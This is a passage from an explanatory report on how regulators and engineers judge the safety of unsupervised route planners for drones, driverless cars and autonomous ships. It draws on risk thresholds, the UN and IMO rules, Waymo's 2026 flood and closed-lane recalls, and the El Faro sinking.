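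The hazard map would not have shown rocks smaller than 25 centimetres, which Verma and colleagues give as the best resolution of the orbital images. A lander can also reach less ground as it descends. A safe point 300 metres to the side that is within reach high up may be out of reach a few seconds later, so the lander has to choose before it can see the ground in full detail.

India's Vikram lander crashed on the Moon in September 2019. S. Somanath, who later headed the Indian Space Research Organisation, explained in 2023 that its engines had produced more thrust than expected and that its errors had built up. The software limited how quickly the lander could turn to correct them. The designers had also required it to land inside a square 500 metres across, with no option to land elsewhere, and it kept gaining speed to get there when it was close to the ground.

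For the next attempt, the agency enlarged the landing area to about 4 km by 2.5 km and allowed the lander to come down anywhere in it if things went wrong. The lander touched down successfully in August 2023. The agency had also improved the sensors and software and added fuel, so the larger area alone doesn't explain the success.

### Choosing the default

Stopping is a good default for Perseverance because the ground under it will be the same tomorrow. Stopping doesn't suit an aircraft or a boat in a storm's path. A driverless taxi that stops may be safe itself but block an ambulance.

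One way to set a default is to compare the cost of acting wrongly with the cost of failing to act. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, W the cost of acting when there is no danger, and F the cost of doing nothing when there is. If acting prevents the harm, the system should act when

p > W / (W + F)

Suppose a needless stop delays a rover by one day, and losing the rover would be as bad as losing 5,000 days. The rover should then stop whenever the chance of losing it is above 0.02%. This is close to what Perseverance does, and it explains why its engineers accept so many false alarms.

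For Auto GCAS, acting wrongly can also be deadly, because a sudden climb in close formation could cause a collision. If a needless climb is a tenth as bad as a crash, the system should act only when the chance of a crash is above 9%. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists the system's requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The ranking makes sense even though preventing collisions is the system's purpose, because a monitor that kept interrupting low-level flying would be dangerous in itself, and pilots would probably want to switch it off.

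The formula covers a choice between acting and not acting, but a car in rising water has more options. Suppose it has stopped at the edge of a flooded street. Staying there has a harm score of 2 if the water remains shallow, because the car blocks the road, and 100 if the water rises. Reversing the way it came scores 5 in either case, because the car might hit something. Staying is better only if the chance of rising water is below about 3%. At 30%, staying has an expected harm of 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 2 = 31.4, more than six times that of reversing.

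"Stop when unsure" is therefore the right rule for this car on most days, but not in a flood. Unless the car estimates whether the water is rising, it can't distinguish the two situations and will stop in both.

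## How safe must an unsupervised planner be?

A planner that chooses without anyone's approval will sometimes choose badly, and somebody has to decide beforehand how often it may do so. Regulators define "safe enough" in four ways: a numerical target, such as one death per million hours; a vehicle at least as safe as one with a competent human in charge; the absence of unreasonable risk; and a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a regulator reviews. Drone regulators rely heavily on numbers, and the shipping code compares autonomous ships with ordinary ones. The new United Nations (UN) rules for driverless cars set no numbers and combine the other three.

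### A number per flight hour

JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, drafts common methods for judging drone flights. Its *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) sets a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For collisions with crewed aircraft, the target is fewer than one per 10 million flight hours where pilots mostly avoid each other by sight, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic controllers separate them. JARUS chose these figures so that drones would endanger bystanders no more than crewed aviation does, a level of risk it regards as socially acceptable.

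The target counts only deaths of people not involved in the flight. Those taking part are expected to accept the risk by informed consent. JARUS leaves pollution, privacy, financial loss and damage to infrastructure to separate assessments, and collisions between two drones to a later edition. The target also excludes deaths caused by not flying, for example when bad weather grounds a defibrillator drone.

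The strictness of a safety target depends on its unit. If the target allows a one-in-a-million chance of disaster per trip, a fleet that makes half a million trips a week would average one disaster every two weeks, even though the risk seems negligible to a passenger. If the target is one in a million per hour and each trip takes half an hour, the same fleet would average one every four weeks.

An hourly target can also favour the more dangerous route. Suppose a drone can fly a one-hour direct route with a risk of 1.5 deaths per million hours, or a two-hour detour with a risk of 0.9. Only the detour meets the target, but it has a 1.8 in a million chance of killing someone, compared with 1.5 in a million for the direct route. A limit per mission would avoid this, though it would allow a ten-minute delivery as much risk as a ten-hour survey.

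JARUS converts the target into requirements with a points system. The operator determines a drone's ground risk class from its size, its top speed, and the highest population density anywhere under the approved flight area and its safety margins. A drone 3 metres across gets a class of 4 over land with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre, and a class of 6 if the area includes a neighbourhood with 4,000 per square kilometre. Safety measures can lower the class, but a drone whose final class is above 7 can't use this method. The ground class and a similar class for air traffic determine which of six assurance levels applies, and higher levels require stronger evidence that the drone will stay under control. A planner can therefore make approval much easier by keeping a route away from one dense neighbourhood.

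The authority approves an operation, which can be a long series of flights, and the approved area can be large enough for many different paths. The planner may choose among them without anyone confirming each route. A remote pilot remains responsible for the flight. JARUS counts an operation as out of control if the drone leaves its route and the pilot can't correct it, or if the outcome of a situation "highly relies on providence".

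Bad weather comes under "adverse operating conditions", one of the areas that the method's 17 safety objectives cover. How thoroughly anyone checks an objective depends on the level of assurance it needs. At the low level, the operator declares that it has met the objective and provides evidence only if the authority asks. At the medium level, it must provide evidence, typically from tests or past flights. At the high level, a competent third party verifies the claim.

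The United States doesn't yet have a final standard for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. Most commercial operators need an individual waiver for each such operation, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a rule, Part 108, that would replace the waivers with a general framework. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* describes the framework as allowing autonomous flight with minimal human supervision. The law requires a final rule by 7 December 2026. In early December the rule was still under White House regulatory review, as it had been since 10 July, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

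The proposal would also require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones, except in busy airspace, on airport approaches and over the most densely populated areas. This would shift part of the job of avoiding collisions from the drone to a pilot who may not see it in time. The FAA reopened public comment on this point in January 2026, and a later report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance.

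### How long it takes to prove a rate

The test used earlier for forecasts without a bad outcome also works for flight hours. If dangerous events occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which has to be 5% or less:

e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln 20 / λ, or about 3 / λ

Showing that a rate is below one in a million hours therefore takes about three million hours with no events, or about 4.7 million hours with one.

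| Rate to show | Event-free hours | Time for 100 drones flying 1,000 hours a year each |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 11 days |
| Below 1 per million | 3 million | 30 years |
| Below 1 per 10 million | 30 million | 300 years |
| Below 1 per billion | 3 billion | 30,000 years |

Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever a software update changes how the planner chooses. No operator can demonstrate the lower rates by flying.

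The drone method avoids this problem by splitting the target in two, since a death on the ground requires both a loss of control and a person in the way. A commenter in a consultation by EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, gives the example of an operation at the third of the six assurance levels, where about 1,000 losses of control would lead to one death. The operator then has to keep losses of control below one per 1,000 hours, which 100 drones could demonstrate in 11 days.

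The other factor of 1,000 comes from a model of where people are and how likely a crash is to kill them. Operators dispute some of this modelling. According to DroneXL's *DCRO* (2025), the drone operators' group DCRO thinks the current edition overstates the danger of drones flying away. The group warns that a device meant to end a stray flight could fail more often than the drone itself and bring it down on a road. It wants authorities to collect flight safety data in a standard form, which would help settle the question. Dutch regulators cut the no-fly strip beside motorways from 150 metres to 25 in 2016 because of similar evidence.

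An average rate can also hide the effect of weather. Suppose the 100 drones complete their 3,000 hours without losing control, but only 1% of that time is in strong gusts. By the same formula, those 30 hours show only that the drones lose control less than once per 10 hours in strong gusts. An authority could reasonably approve this fleet for calm weather but not for strong gusts, even though it meets the target on average.

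### The careful driver and unreasonable risk

In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle standards adopted two sets of rules for automated driving, as FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* reports. One is a regulation that countries can use to approve vehicles before sale, as EU members do. The other is a global technical regulation, and each signatory, including the United States, decides whether to write it into its own law.

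Under both the draft global regulation and the UN regulation, an automated driving system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports this standard for the global regulation, and Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* reports it for the UN regulation.

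Neither part of the standard includes a number. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global text, found no quantitative performance requirements. The draft does say the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". No manufacturer could guarantee that for millions of cars, so in practice approval depends on what counts as reasonable.

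"Unreasonable risk" is a term from the ISO standards for vehicle safety. ISO 26262, which deals with faults in a vehicle's electronics, defines it roughly as risk that society's moral values make unacceptable in a given context. ISO 21448 applies the same test to hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera mistaking a sheet of water for dry road. A planner that chooses a flooded route would usually come under ISO 21448, because its sensors and software are working as designed. An engineer cannot use either definition to determine whether one death per 100 million kilometres is reasonable.

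Manufacturers have a lot of freedom in applying the "competent and careful" standard, even though it sounds more concrete. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a draft listed on a regulation-tracking site, describes the careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers have to explain how they apply it, but the guidance doesn't favor any one approach. One company might simulate an attentive driver's reactions to a child running into the road, while another compares crash rates. Neither comparison accounts for a human driver's option to check the forecast and stay home, which is often the most careful choice in a storm.

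This omission matters for route planning because the rules are mostly about driving. Connected Automated Driving describes the system as performing tactical and operational functions, such as changing lanes and braking. Engineers usually call the choice of route and departure time strategic and treat it as separate from the driving task, so a car could meet the rules for driving on a route its planner should not have chosen.

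The rules affect route choice mainly through the operating limits. The manufacturer must define the roads, speeds, areas and weather the system is designed for, and the system may be active only within those limits, according to All About Industries' *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles*. If the limits exclude standing water, the planner must keep the car out of it, which is possible only if the car's sensors or data show where the water is. A cloudburst can also put a car outside its limits during a trip. A proposed change to the guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs as *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would call this a failure to meet the conditions instead of a "violation".

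The rules don't require a person to confirm each trip. If the design relies on a driver to take over, the car must give a clear warning in good time.

### What a safety case adds

Since the standard has no pass mark, the manufacturer has to argue that its system meets it. At a UN session in March, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that the rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring of cars in service (minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must also have audited safety management systems covering the whole life of the product and show that their test environments, including simulations, are credible.

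A safety case begins with a claim and divides it into smaller claims that somebody can test. For a car on winter roads, part of it might read:

1. The car never drives too fast to stop on ice.
2. This is because it recognises likely ice from the temperature and forecast, measures wheel slip, and slows down when either suggests ice.
3. The evidence is 400 runs on a frozen test track, 50,000 simulated trips and a winter of supervised driving.

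A reviewer can question any line of a safety case. For example, the simulated ice might have more grip than real ice, or all 400 runs might have taken place in daylight. A safety case is also much better than a crash rate for hazards too rare to count, because the manufacturer can test a car on ice a hundred times before any customer drives on it.

Like a computed risk, though, a safety case leaves out any hazard that nobody thought of, so a car can still drive into a river even if the argument about ice is flawless. Under a safety case, reviewers also judge how much risk is acceptable because the law doesn't set the limit, so two authorities could read the same 500 pages and disagree without either misreading the rule.

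The UN regulation wasn't yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July. It will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so the earliest adoption date is the end of January 2027. China told the UN forum that its national regulation would build on the global text and add more detailed requirements.

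Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States won't copy the UN rules, because American vehicle standards must by law be specific and objective, and a safety case is neither. The US road safety regulator is working on guidance instead. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it asked in July 2026 for comments on possible chapters about safety cases, remote assistance and other topics, with a deadline a year later.

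The European Commission's proposed changes of October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, include a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Such failures undermine the earlier arithmetic, which assumed that events are independent, because cars that run the same planner can make the same mistake on the same night. A fleet that averages 26 disasters a year might have none for eleven months and then 26 in one storm.

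### Does the EU AI Act require human oversight?

Since 2022, EU approval rules for fully driverless vehicles have required the manufacturer to document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks to passengers and other road users (European Commission, Regulation 2022/1426).

The EU AI Act separately requires that people be able to oversee and stop high-risk AI systems, but this duty doesn't apply directly to driverless cars or drones. As adopted in 2024, the Act exempts AI from most of its requirements if the AI is in a product covered by certain older EU laws, including those on motor vehicles, civil aviation (which covers drones) and marine equipment. The Commission must take the Act's requirements, including human oversight, into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Ships are a less clear case, because the marine equipment law covers individual pieces of equipment,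 not the whole vessel.

A driverless car in the EU may therefore have to allow for human intervention one day, but that duty would come from vehicle law. The AI Act doesn't give a passenger or remote operator the right to approve a route.

### Ships: as safe as a conventional one

Under IMO's voluntary code, autonomous ships should reach the level of safety, security and environmental protection "expected of a conventional ship", according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*. They must also comply with SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, which already requires voyage plans to anticipate known hazards and bad weather.

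The conventional ship, like the careful driver, is a safety standard with no number attached, and even a numerical standard would be hard to test against. Suppose conventional ships of some type sink once per 1,000 ship-years of service. Showing that autonomous ships do no worse would take 3,000 ship-years without a sinking, or 30 years for a fleet of 100. Few ships sail without a crew today, although a growing number are in trials (PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* (2026)), so the evidence will have to come mostly from tests and argument, as it does for cars.

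The code is much clearer about the role of people. The NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* describes a late draft that defines an autonomous ship as one with systems designed and proved to work without human assistance. The master of such a ship must still approve the voyage plan, as described earlier, and keeps overall responsibility even when ashore. The drone method and the UN driving rules don't require a person to confirm the route.

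Requiring a person to check every plan is easier at sea than on the road. A cargo ship might need a new voyage plan every week or two, while a driverless taxi fleet that makes half a million trips a week needs a plan for each one. At one minute per trip, the taxi company would need over 200 people checking routes 40 hours a week.

The shipping code may change before it becomes mandatory. The committee planned to set up a working group in December 2026 to prepare for a period of gathering experience, and work on a mandatory version should continue in 2028. IMO expects to adopt that version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032 (Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026)).

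### Waymo's crash record

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, enough to compare their safety with that of human drivers using real crashes. The benchmark is police-reported crashes involving human drivers on similar roads in the same cities, adjusted for the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most.

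| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Any reported injury, San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Any reported injury, Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| Any reported injury, Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |

These rates imply about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, and about 183 crashes with any injury where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Chance can't explain differences this large. The percentages vary between cities mainly because the human rates do. Among the cities in the table, the human rates differ by a factor of more than three, while Waymo's differ by about half.

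The human figures include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so they don't represent the UN's careful driver. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than the average driver, so they would beat any group of careful drivers whose crash rate was more than 18% of the average. They are probably safer than careful drivers, but nobody can confirm this because nobody records how many miles careful drivers drive. Waymo gives this as its reason for not calculating the comparison, although it does test its software against a model of an attentive, sober driver before release.

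A 25-million-mile study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for people driving recent car models, so newer vehicles alone don't explain the difference. Waymo also tested its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

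Waymo argues that waiting for perfect technology would lead to more deaths, and cites research from the policy institute RAND that found that deploying cars that drive slightly better than humans early could prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. In an earlier update, Waymo estimated that its cars, driving over 4 million miles a week, were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. This is a strong argument for letting the cars keep driving where they have this record.

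Hawkins (2026) reported that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. Waymo itself says that the comparison covers only surface streets in cities without much snow, and that there are too few miles to compare deaths separately. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, Waymo would need about 300 million miles without one to show that it did better.

Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, to match the way police count vehicles. If one of its taxis stopped suddenly and two other cars collided while avoiding it, the crash wouldn't count. Harm from a taxi that blocked an ambulance wouldn't count either.

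Waymo's record is less useful for judging an unsupervised planner for two reasons. The cars can ask remote staff for information when a situation confuses them, so the record reflects both the software and those staff. It also combines every software version since the service began. For a new version, Waymo relies on tests before release and on its safety case, and it says the crash comparison isn't meant to establish whether the system is "safe enough".

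The biggest problem for route planning is rare weather. Waymo's method compares drivers in the same places but doesn't adjust separately for weather. Suppose 0.1% of its miles, or 271,300, were in flash-flood conditions, where human drivers have 10 injury crashes per million miles. Human drivers would have had about 3 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo's cars, if they were ten times worse, would have had 27. Those 27 could already be among the 183 injury crashes in the data, and the overall figure would still be 82% fewer than human drivers.

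Nothing suggests that Waymo's cars are ten times worse in floods, but the average can't rule it out. Waymo could settle the question by publishing its crash counts and miles driven for each type of weather, though the matching rates for human drivers would be harder to find.

Collecting enough miles would also take a long time. At 4 million miles a week, a fleet with new software would need about three and a half weeks without a serious-injury crash to show that it has fewer of them than human drivers. In flash-flood conditions, the fleet would drive only 4,000 miles a week and would need about 300,000 miles without an injury crash to show that it beats the assumed human rate. That would take about 75 weeks, and the company would almost certainly have changed the software by then. The company therefore has to find hazards such as flooded roads, which have already led to a Waymo recall, by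 testing and by investigating single incidents.

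## What happened when driverless cars met flooded roads?

On 20 April 2026, in heavy rain in San Antonio, Texas, an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo later told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, that the car had detected water it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed" (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The flood washed the car into Salado Creek, but nobody was hurt.

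Waymo's cars had driven into water before. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of a report to the regulator, describes one that drove through standing water in Austin at 20 mph in October 2025, with property damage but no reported injuries. Texas Public Radio (2026) reported that floodwater had also stranded a Waymo car in San Antonio earlier in April.

Waymo had paused its San Francisco service in December 2025 because of a flood warning (KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*). On 20 April, two flash flood warnings were in effect around San Antonio, both tagged as a "considerable" threat (FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*). If they were issued before the car reached the water, a similar pause might have kept it off that road.

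Waymo's safety board decided on a recall four days later. It covers 3,791 vehicles, all owned by Waymo. According to the filing, a car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane it may be unable to cross. Waymo had already tightened the operating limits on the day of the flood as an interim remedy, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding.

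Waymo left the form's space for the cause blank and described the final remedy as still in development. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter to the company dated 11 May, lists the remedy as not supplied and requires an amended report. No amended report with a final remedy appears to have been published by early December.

### Why a car might slow down and go in

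Waymo hasn't published what its planner tries to minimise, so the figures here are only an illustration. Suppose stopping costs $50 in delay, entering impassable water costs $100,000, and driving through shallow water costs nothing. If p is the probability that the water is impassable, the two choices cost

stopping: $50
entering: p × $100,000

Entering has the lower expected cost only if p is below 50 / 100,000, which is 0.05%, or one flooded road in 2,000. A car that has just classed the water as possibly impassable would rarely have grounds for an estimate that low. If p were 1%, entering would cost $1,000 on average, 20 times as much as stopping.

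Slowing down reduces the risk of skidding in shallow water, but it doesn't stop a strong current from carrying the car away. Suppose that crossing shallow water costs $200 on average at full speed, because the car may skid, and $5 at low speed. Going in slowly, as a careful driver does with a puddle, then has the lowest expected cost whenever p is below about 0.045%. A planner that treats a flood as a large puddle will also slow down and go in.

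Several faults could produce the behaviour in the filing, and each needs a different repair. The software may have underestimated the probability that the water was impassable. It may have followed a fixed rule to slow down for water, without estimating probabilities. Or it may have treated stopping in a fast lane as very risky because another vehicle could hit the car from behind. A 1% chance of a $50,000 collision would add $500 to the cost of stopping and raise the threshold from 0.05% to 0.55%. This last explanation would fit a defect that Waymo describes only on higher-speed roads, but nothing in the filing confirms it.

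Late detection is another possibility. A car travelling at 40 mph needs about 53 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared. However, the filing describes a car that doesn't stop after detecting the water, which sounds more like a bad decision than late detection.

The choice of risk measure also affects whether the car enters. If the probability of losing the car is 0.03%, entering has an expected cost of $30, so a planner that minimises expected cost would enter. A planner that uses CVaR over the worst 1% of cases would compare $3,000 for entering with $50 for stopping, and would stop. Over 10,000 such crossings, the first planner would lose three cars on average but still save $200,000 overall compared with the second. That might be acceptable on financial grounds if all the cars were empty.

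### Atlanta and San Francisco

After the April flood, Waymo suspended its San Antonio service for longer than it ever had before, according to Traffic Technology Today. In early May, one of its cars made the opposite mistake in Austin, where it stalled on North Lamar Boulevard because of water on the road while witnesses saw human drivers get through easily in the next lane.

Heavy rain then reached Atlanta. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) describes a Waymo car stalled with water close to its headlights. On 20 May, a newspaper reporter rode in another Waymo car that drove through flooded roads several times before leaving her stranded. Waymo paused service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin.

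The Atlanta cars drove into the water a month after Waymo tightened the operating limits on its whole fleet. Either the limits didn't cover those streets in that weather, or they failed to keep the cars out. Waymo told AccuWeather that it monitors forecasts, alerts and live conditions, and that it was adding safeguards, including limits on access to areas where flash floods could occur.

On 18 November a storm dropped 59 mm of rain on central San Francisco, nearly as much as the city usually gets in all of November. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that Waymo had monitored the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road before pausing the service at about 11 a.m. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, counted at least five cars stuck in flooded streets. A passenger in one was stuck at a flooded intersection for half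 an hour before remote staff moved the car to the right-hand lane.

CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes one car that blocked traffic at Oak and Cole Streets and another that sat disabled on a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard. Some of the stuck cars may have stopped to avoid deep water, while others may have driven into it and broken down. The reports don't distinguish between these cases. A fix that made the cars stop for water more often would prevent breakdowns but could block more streets.

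Service resumed the next day. Waymo stopped earlier for the next storm, pausing its Bay Area service before the storm arrived, at 4 a.m. on 23 November, because of public safety advice and forecasts of heavy rain and unusually high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company wrote, as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

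### When stopping is the mistake

The car at Oak and Cole had stopped in the lane with the least water, so it blocked the easiest way through for everyone else. If a planner counts only its own car's delay, it will underestimate how much a cautious stop like this disrupts other people.

The same invented figures show how much the threshold depends on who is affected. In the second row of this table, the car blocks 200 drivers for ten minutes each, with their time valued at $20 an hour. In the third, the car carries a passenger who has a 10% chance of dying if the water is impassable, and a death counts as a $10 million loss.

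| Situation | Cost of stopping | Loss if the water is impassable | Enter only if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty car, quiet street | $50 | $100,000 | 0.05% |
| Empty car, busy street | $717 | $100,000 | 0.72% |
| Passenger, quiet street | $50 | $1.1 million | 0.0045% |

The strictest threshold is about 160 times lower than the loosest. A car that used the same threshold everywhere would take too much risk with a passenger on a quiet street, or be too cautious when empty on a busy one. Even the loosest threshold would keep a car out of water with a 1% chance of being impassable, so avoiding blocked traffic is a weak reason to drive into a flood.

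A driverless car that notices floodwater early enough can turn off or pull over before reaching it. Once the car is in a flooded intersection, its remaining choices may all be bad, so it is better to look for somewhere else to stop. KTVU reported that during the December 2025 power cut in San Francisco, Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections where the traffic lights had failed, and other drivers had to steer around them. Stopping was the cars' fallback, and it caused trouble for other drivers even though nothing was wrong with the road.

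Remote staff can help with a single car, but half an hour is a long time for it to block a flooded street. A storm can also trap several cars at once, as this one did, and the staff then have to decide which to move first.

### Restricting where cars go

Tighter operating limits and repaired software reduce the danger in different ways. The expected number of cars that enter floodwater is

flooded roads met × chance of entering each one

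Operating limits reduce the number of flooded roads a fleet meets, and a repair to the car's decision-making reduces the chance that it enters one. Suppose a fleet meets 200 flooded roads in a season and enters 5% of them, which makes 10 entries. Limits that keep the cars away from 90% of those roads would reduce this to one entry, as would a repair that cuts the chance of entering to 0.5%. With both, the fleet would average one entry every ten seasons.

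The limits depend on someone knowing where the water will be, so cars can still meet flooded roads that forecasts and maps missed, such as a street where a drain has just blocked. If Waymo has changed only the limits, a car that meets such a road is as likely to drive into the water as it was in April. A repair would help there because it doesn't need a forecast.

Limits are still the right first step. Waymo could apply them on the day of the accident, but was still working on the repair long afterwards. Testing a repair also takes time. To show that a car enters fewer than 0.5% of the flooded roads it meets, Waymo would need about 600 tests, with the car staying out of the water in every one, and the tests would have to resemble real floods. It would also need tests on shallow water to show that the new software doesn't stop at every puddle.

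The repair may not cover the whole problem. A Waymo spokesperson, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), called the defect an "area of improvement" specific to higher-speed roads. NHTSA also describes the defect as limited to those roads. A repair with the same limit might not help a car at a flooded city intersection.

It is harder to say how tight the limits should be. Before the November storm, Waymo reduced its fleet without stopping it. Halving a fleet halves the expected number of stranded cars, but each remaining passenger faces the same risk as before. A pause in the middle of a storm also comes late for cars already on the road, which still have to drive through the flooding to reach somewhere safe. The pause on 23 November avoided both problems because it began before the storm.

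A full pause also carries risk, because some passengers will drive themselves or call a human driver, and on ordinary roads Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do. That record is little evidence of how the cars handle floods, though, and city officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel, so many of the lost trips were probably unnecessary. Pausing early was a reasonable choice for a taxi service in that storm, but it would be a worse choice for a fleet of ambulances.

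### The closed freeway lanes

Closed freeway lanes were a second test of Waymo's operating limits. The trouble began in the spring, when the company's cars entered construction zones 13 times. In April, six cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

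This time Waymo explained that its cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, had put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A car with the second fault might detect the cones and still drive between them to avoid another hazard. In June Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow down when the car may be in one. It began to resume freeway service on 25 June. The flood filing contains no such explanation, so outsiders can't judge whether the planned repair will address the right fault.

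The repair didn't end the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) says the company made a change on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Wilkins calls the change a software update, but the wording suggests a tighter limit on where the cars went. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed.

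Eight entries in 37 days is about one every four and a half days. At that rate, Waymo would have needed about two weeks without an entry to show that the change had reduced the problem at all. The three new entries show that cars could still reach and enter closed lanes. They don't show that the change made things worse, because they happened on one day and may share a single cause.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped freeway driving nationwide. On 19 November it filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles. As of 30 November it had no final remedy, so Waymo was once again relying on keeping its cars away from the hazard. This limit is much easier to enforce than the one for floods, because the locations of freeways, unlike those of future floods, are already mapped.

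Waymo and the department agree on most of the facts but judge them differently. Waymo attributes its cars' driving into closed freeway lanes to unusual circumstances and notes that this caused no collisions or injuries (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). A spokesperson told Engadget that the recalls were "standard steps" in the company's approach to safety (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working.

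The department has the better argument about the freeways. Eleven entries without an injury are compatible with up to a 24% chance of injury per entry, at 95% confidence, and the workers had no say in whether to take that risk. Waymo could strengthen its case by publishing how many closed lanes its cars met and avoided, since eleven entries would show that the software is unreliable if the cars had met 100 closed lanes, but that it almost always works if they had met 100,000.

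Even then, Waymo would need to show that its next repair had fixed the fault. NHTSA is also investigating whether a software update in late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of those violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

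## What should an operator check before approving a route?

A person must approve some plans before the vehicle moves, such as those for autonomous ships or the Mars drives that Claude planned. An approver who sees only a line on a map and a figure such as "risk 2%" can't judge the plan well. The route may be best under a risk measure the approver wouldn't have chosen, and the 2% may come from yesterday's forecast.

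An approver needs seven things, which should fit on one page:

| Item | What the approver should see | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Objective and risk limit | What the planner minimised, and whether the limit covers each leg or the whole mission | A 5% limit on each of ten legs |
| Hazard inputs | The source of each one, when someone observed it, and whether anything newer exists | A storm position from last night |
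| Deciding assumptions | The few inputs that would change the route if they were wrong | A choice that depends on a guess |
| Best rejected alternatives | Two or three other plans, with the reason each one lost | A much safer route that lost by ten minutes |
| Narrowest margin | Where and when the vehicle comes closest to a limit | A good average that hides one bad spot |
| Fallbacks | What the vehicle will do at each stage, and how long that option lasts | A shelter that is out of reach after noon |
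| Cancellation | The changes that end the approval | A plan approved at 8:00 that starts at 11:00 |

### El Faro and the age of a forecast

The cargo ship El Faro left Jacksonville, Florida, for San Juan, Puerto Rico, on the evening of 29 September 2015. It sank in Hurricane Joaquin near the Bahamas on 1 October, and all 33 people aboard died. The captain chose the route himself, with help from the Bon Voyage System (BVS), a program that mapped the storm's forecast track, winds and waves. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Sinking of US Cargo Vessel SS El Faro* (2017), uses emails and bridge recordings to work out what he knew.

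BVS took its storm positions from the National Hurricane Center. So did the text bulletins that the bridge received by satellite, usually within minutes. The BVS files contained the same information about six hours later, and they went only to the captain's email address, where he had to download them. On the last night these delays added up:

| Event | Time | Age of the storm forecast |
|---|---|---|
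| The Hurricane Center issues a forecast | 16:49, 30 September | 0 |
| The provider emails it in a BVS file | 23:02 | 6 h 13 min |
| The captain downloads the file | 04:45, 1 October | 11 h 56 min |

A new bulletin reached the bridge two minutes after the download. At 05:03 the captain said he was getting conflicting reports of where the storm's centre was. According to the NTSB, he most likely didn't realise the bulletin was more current than BVS.

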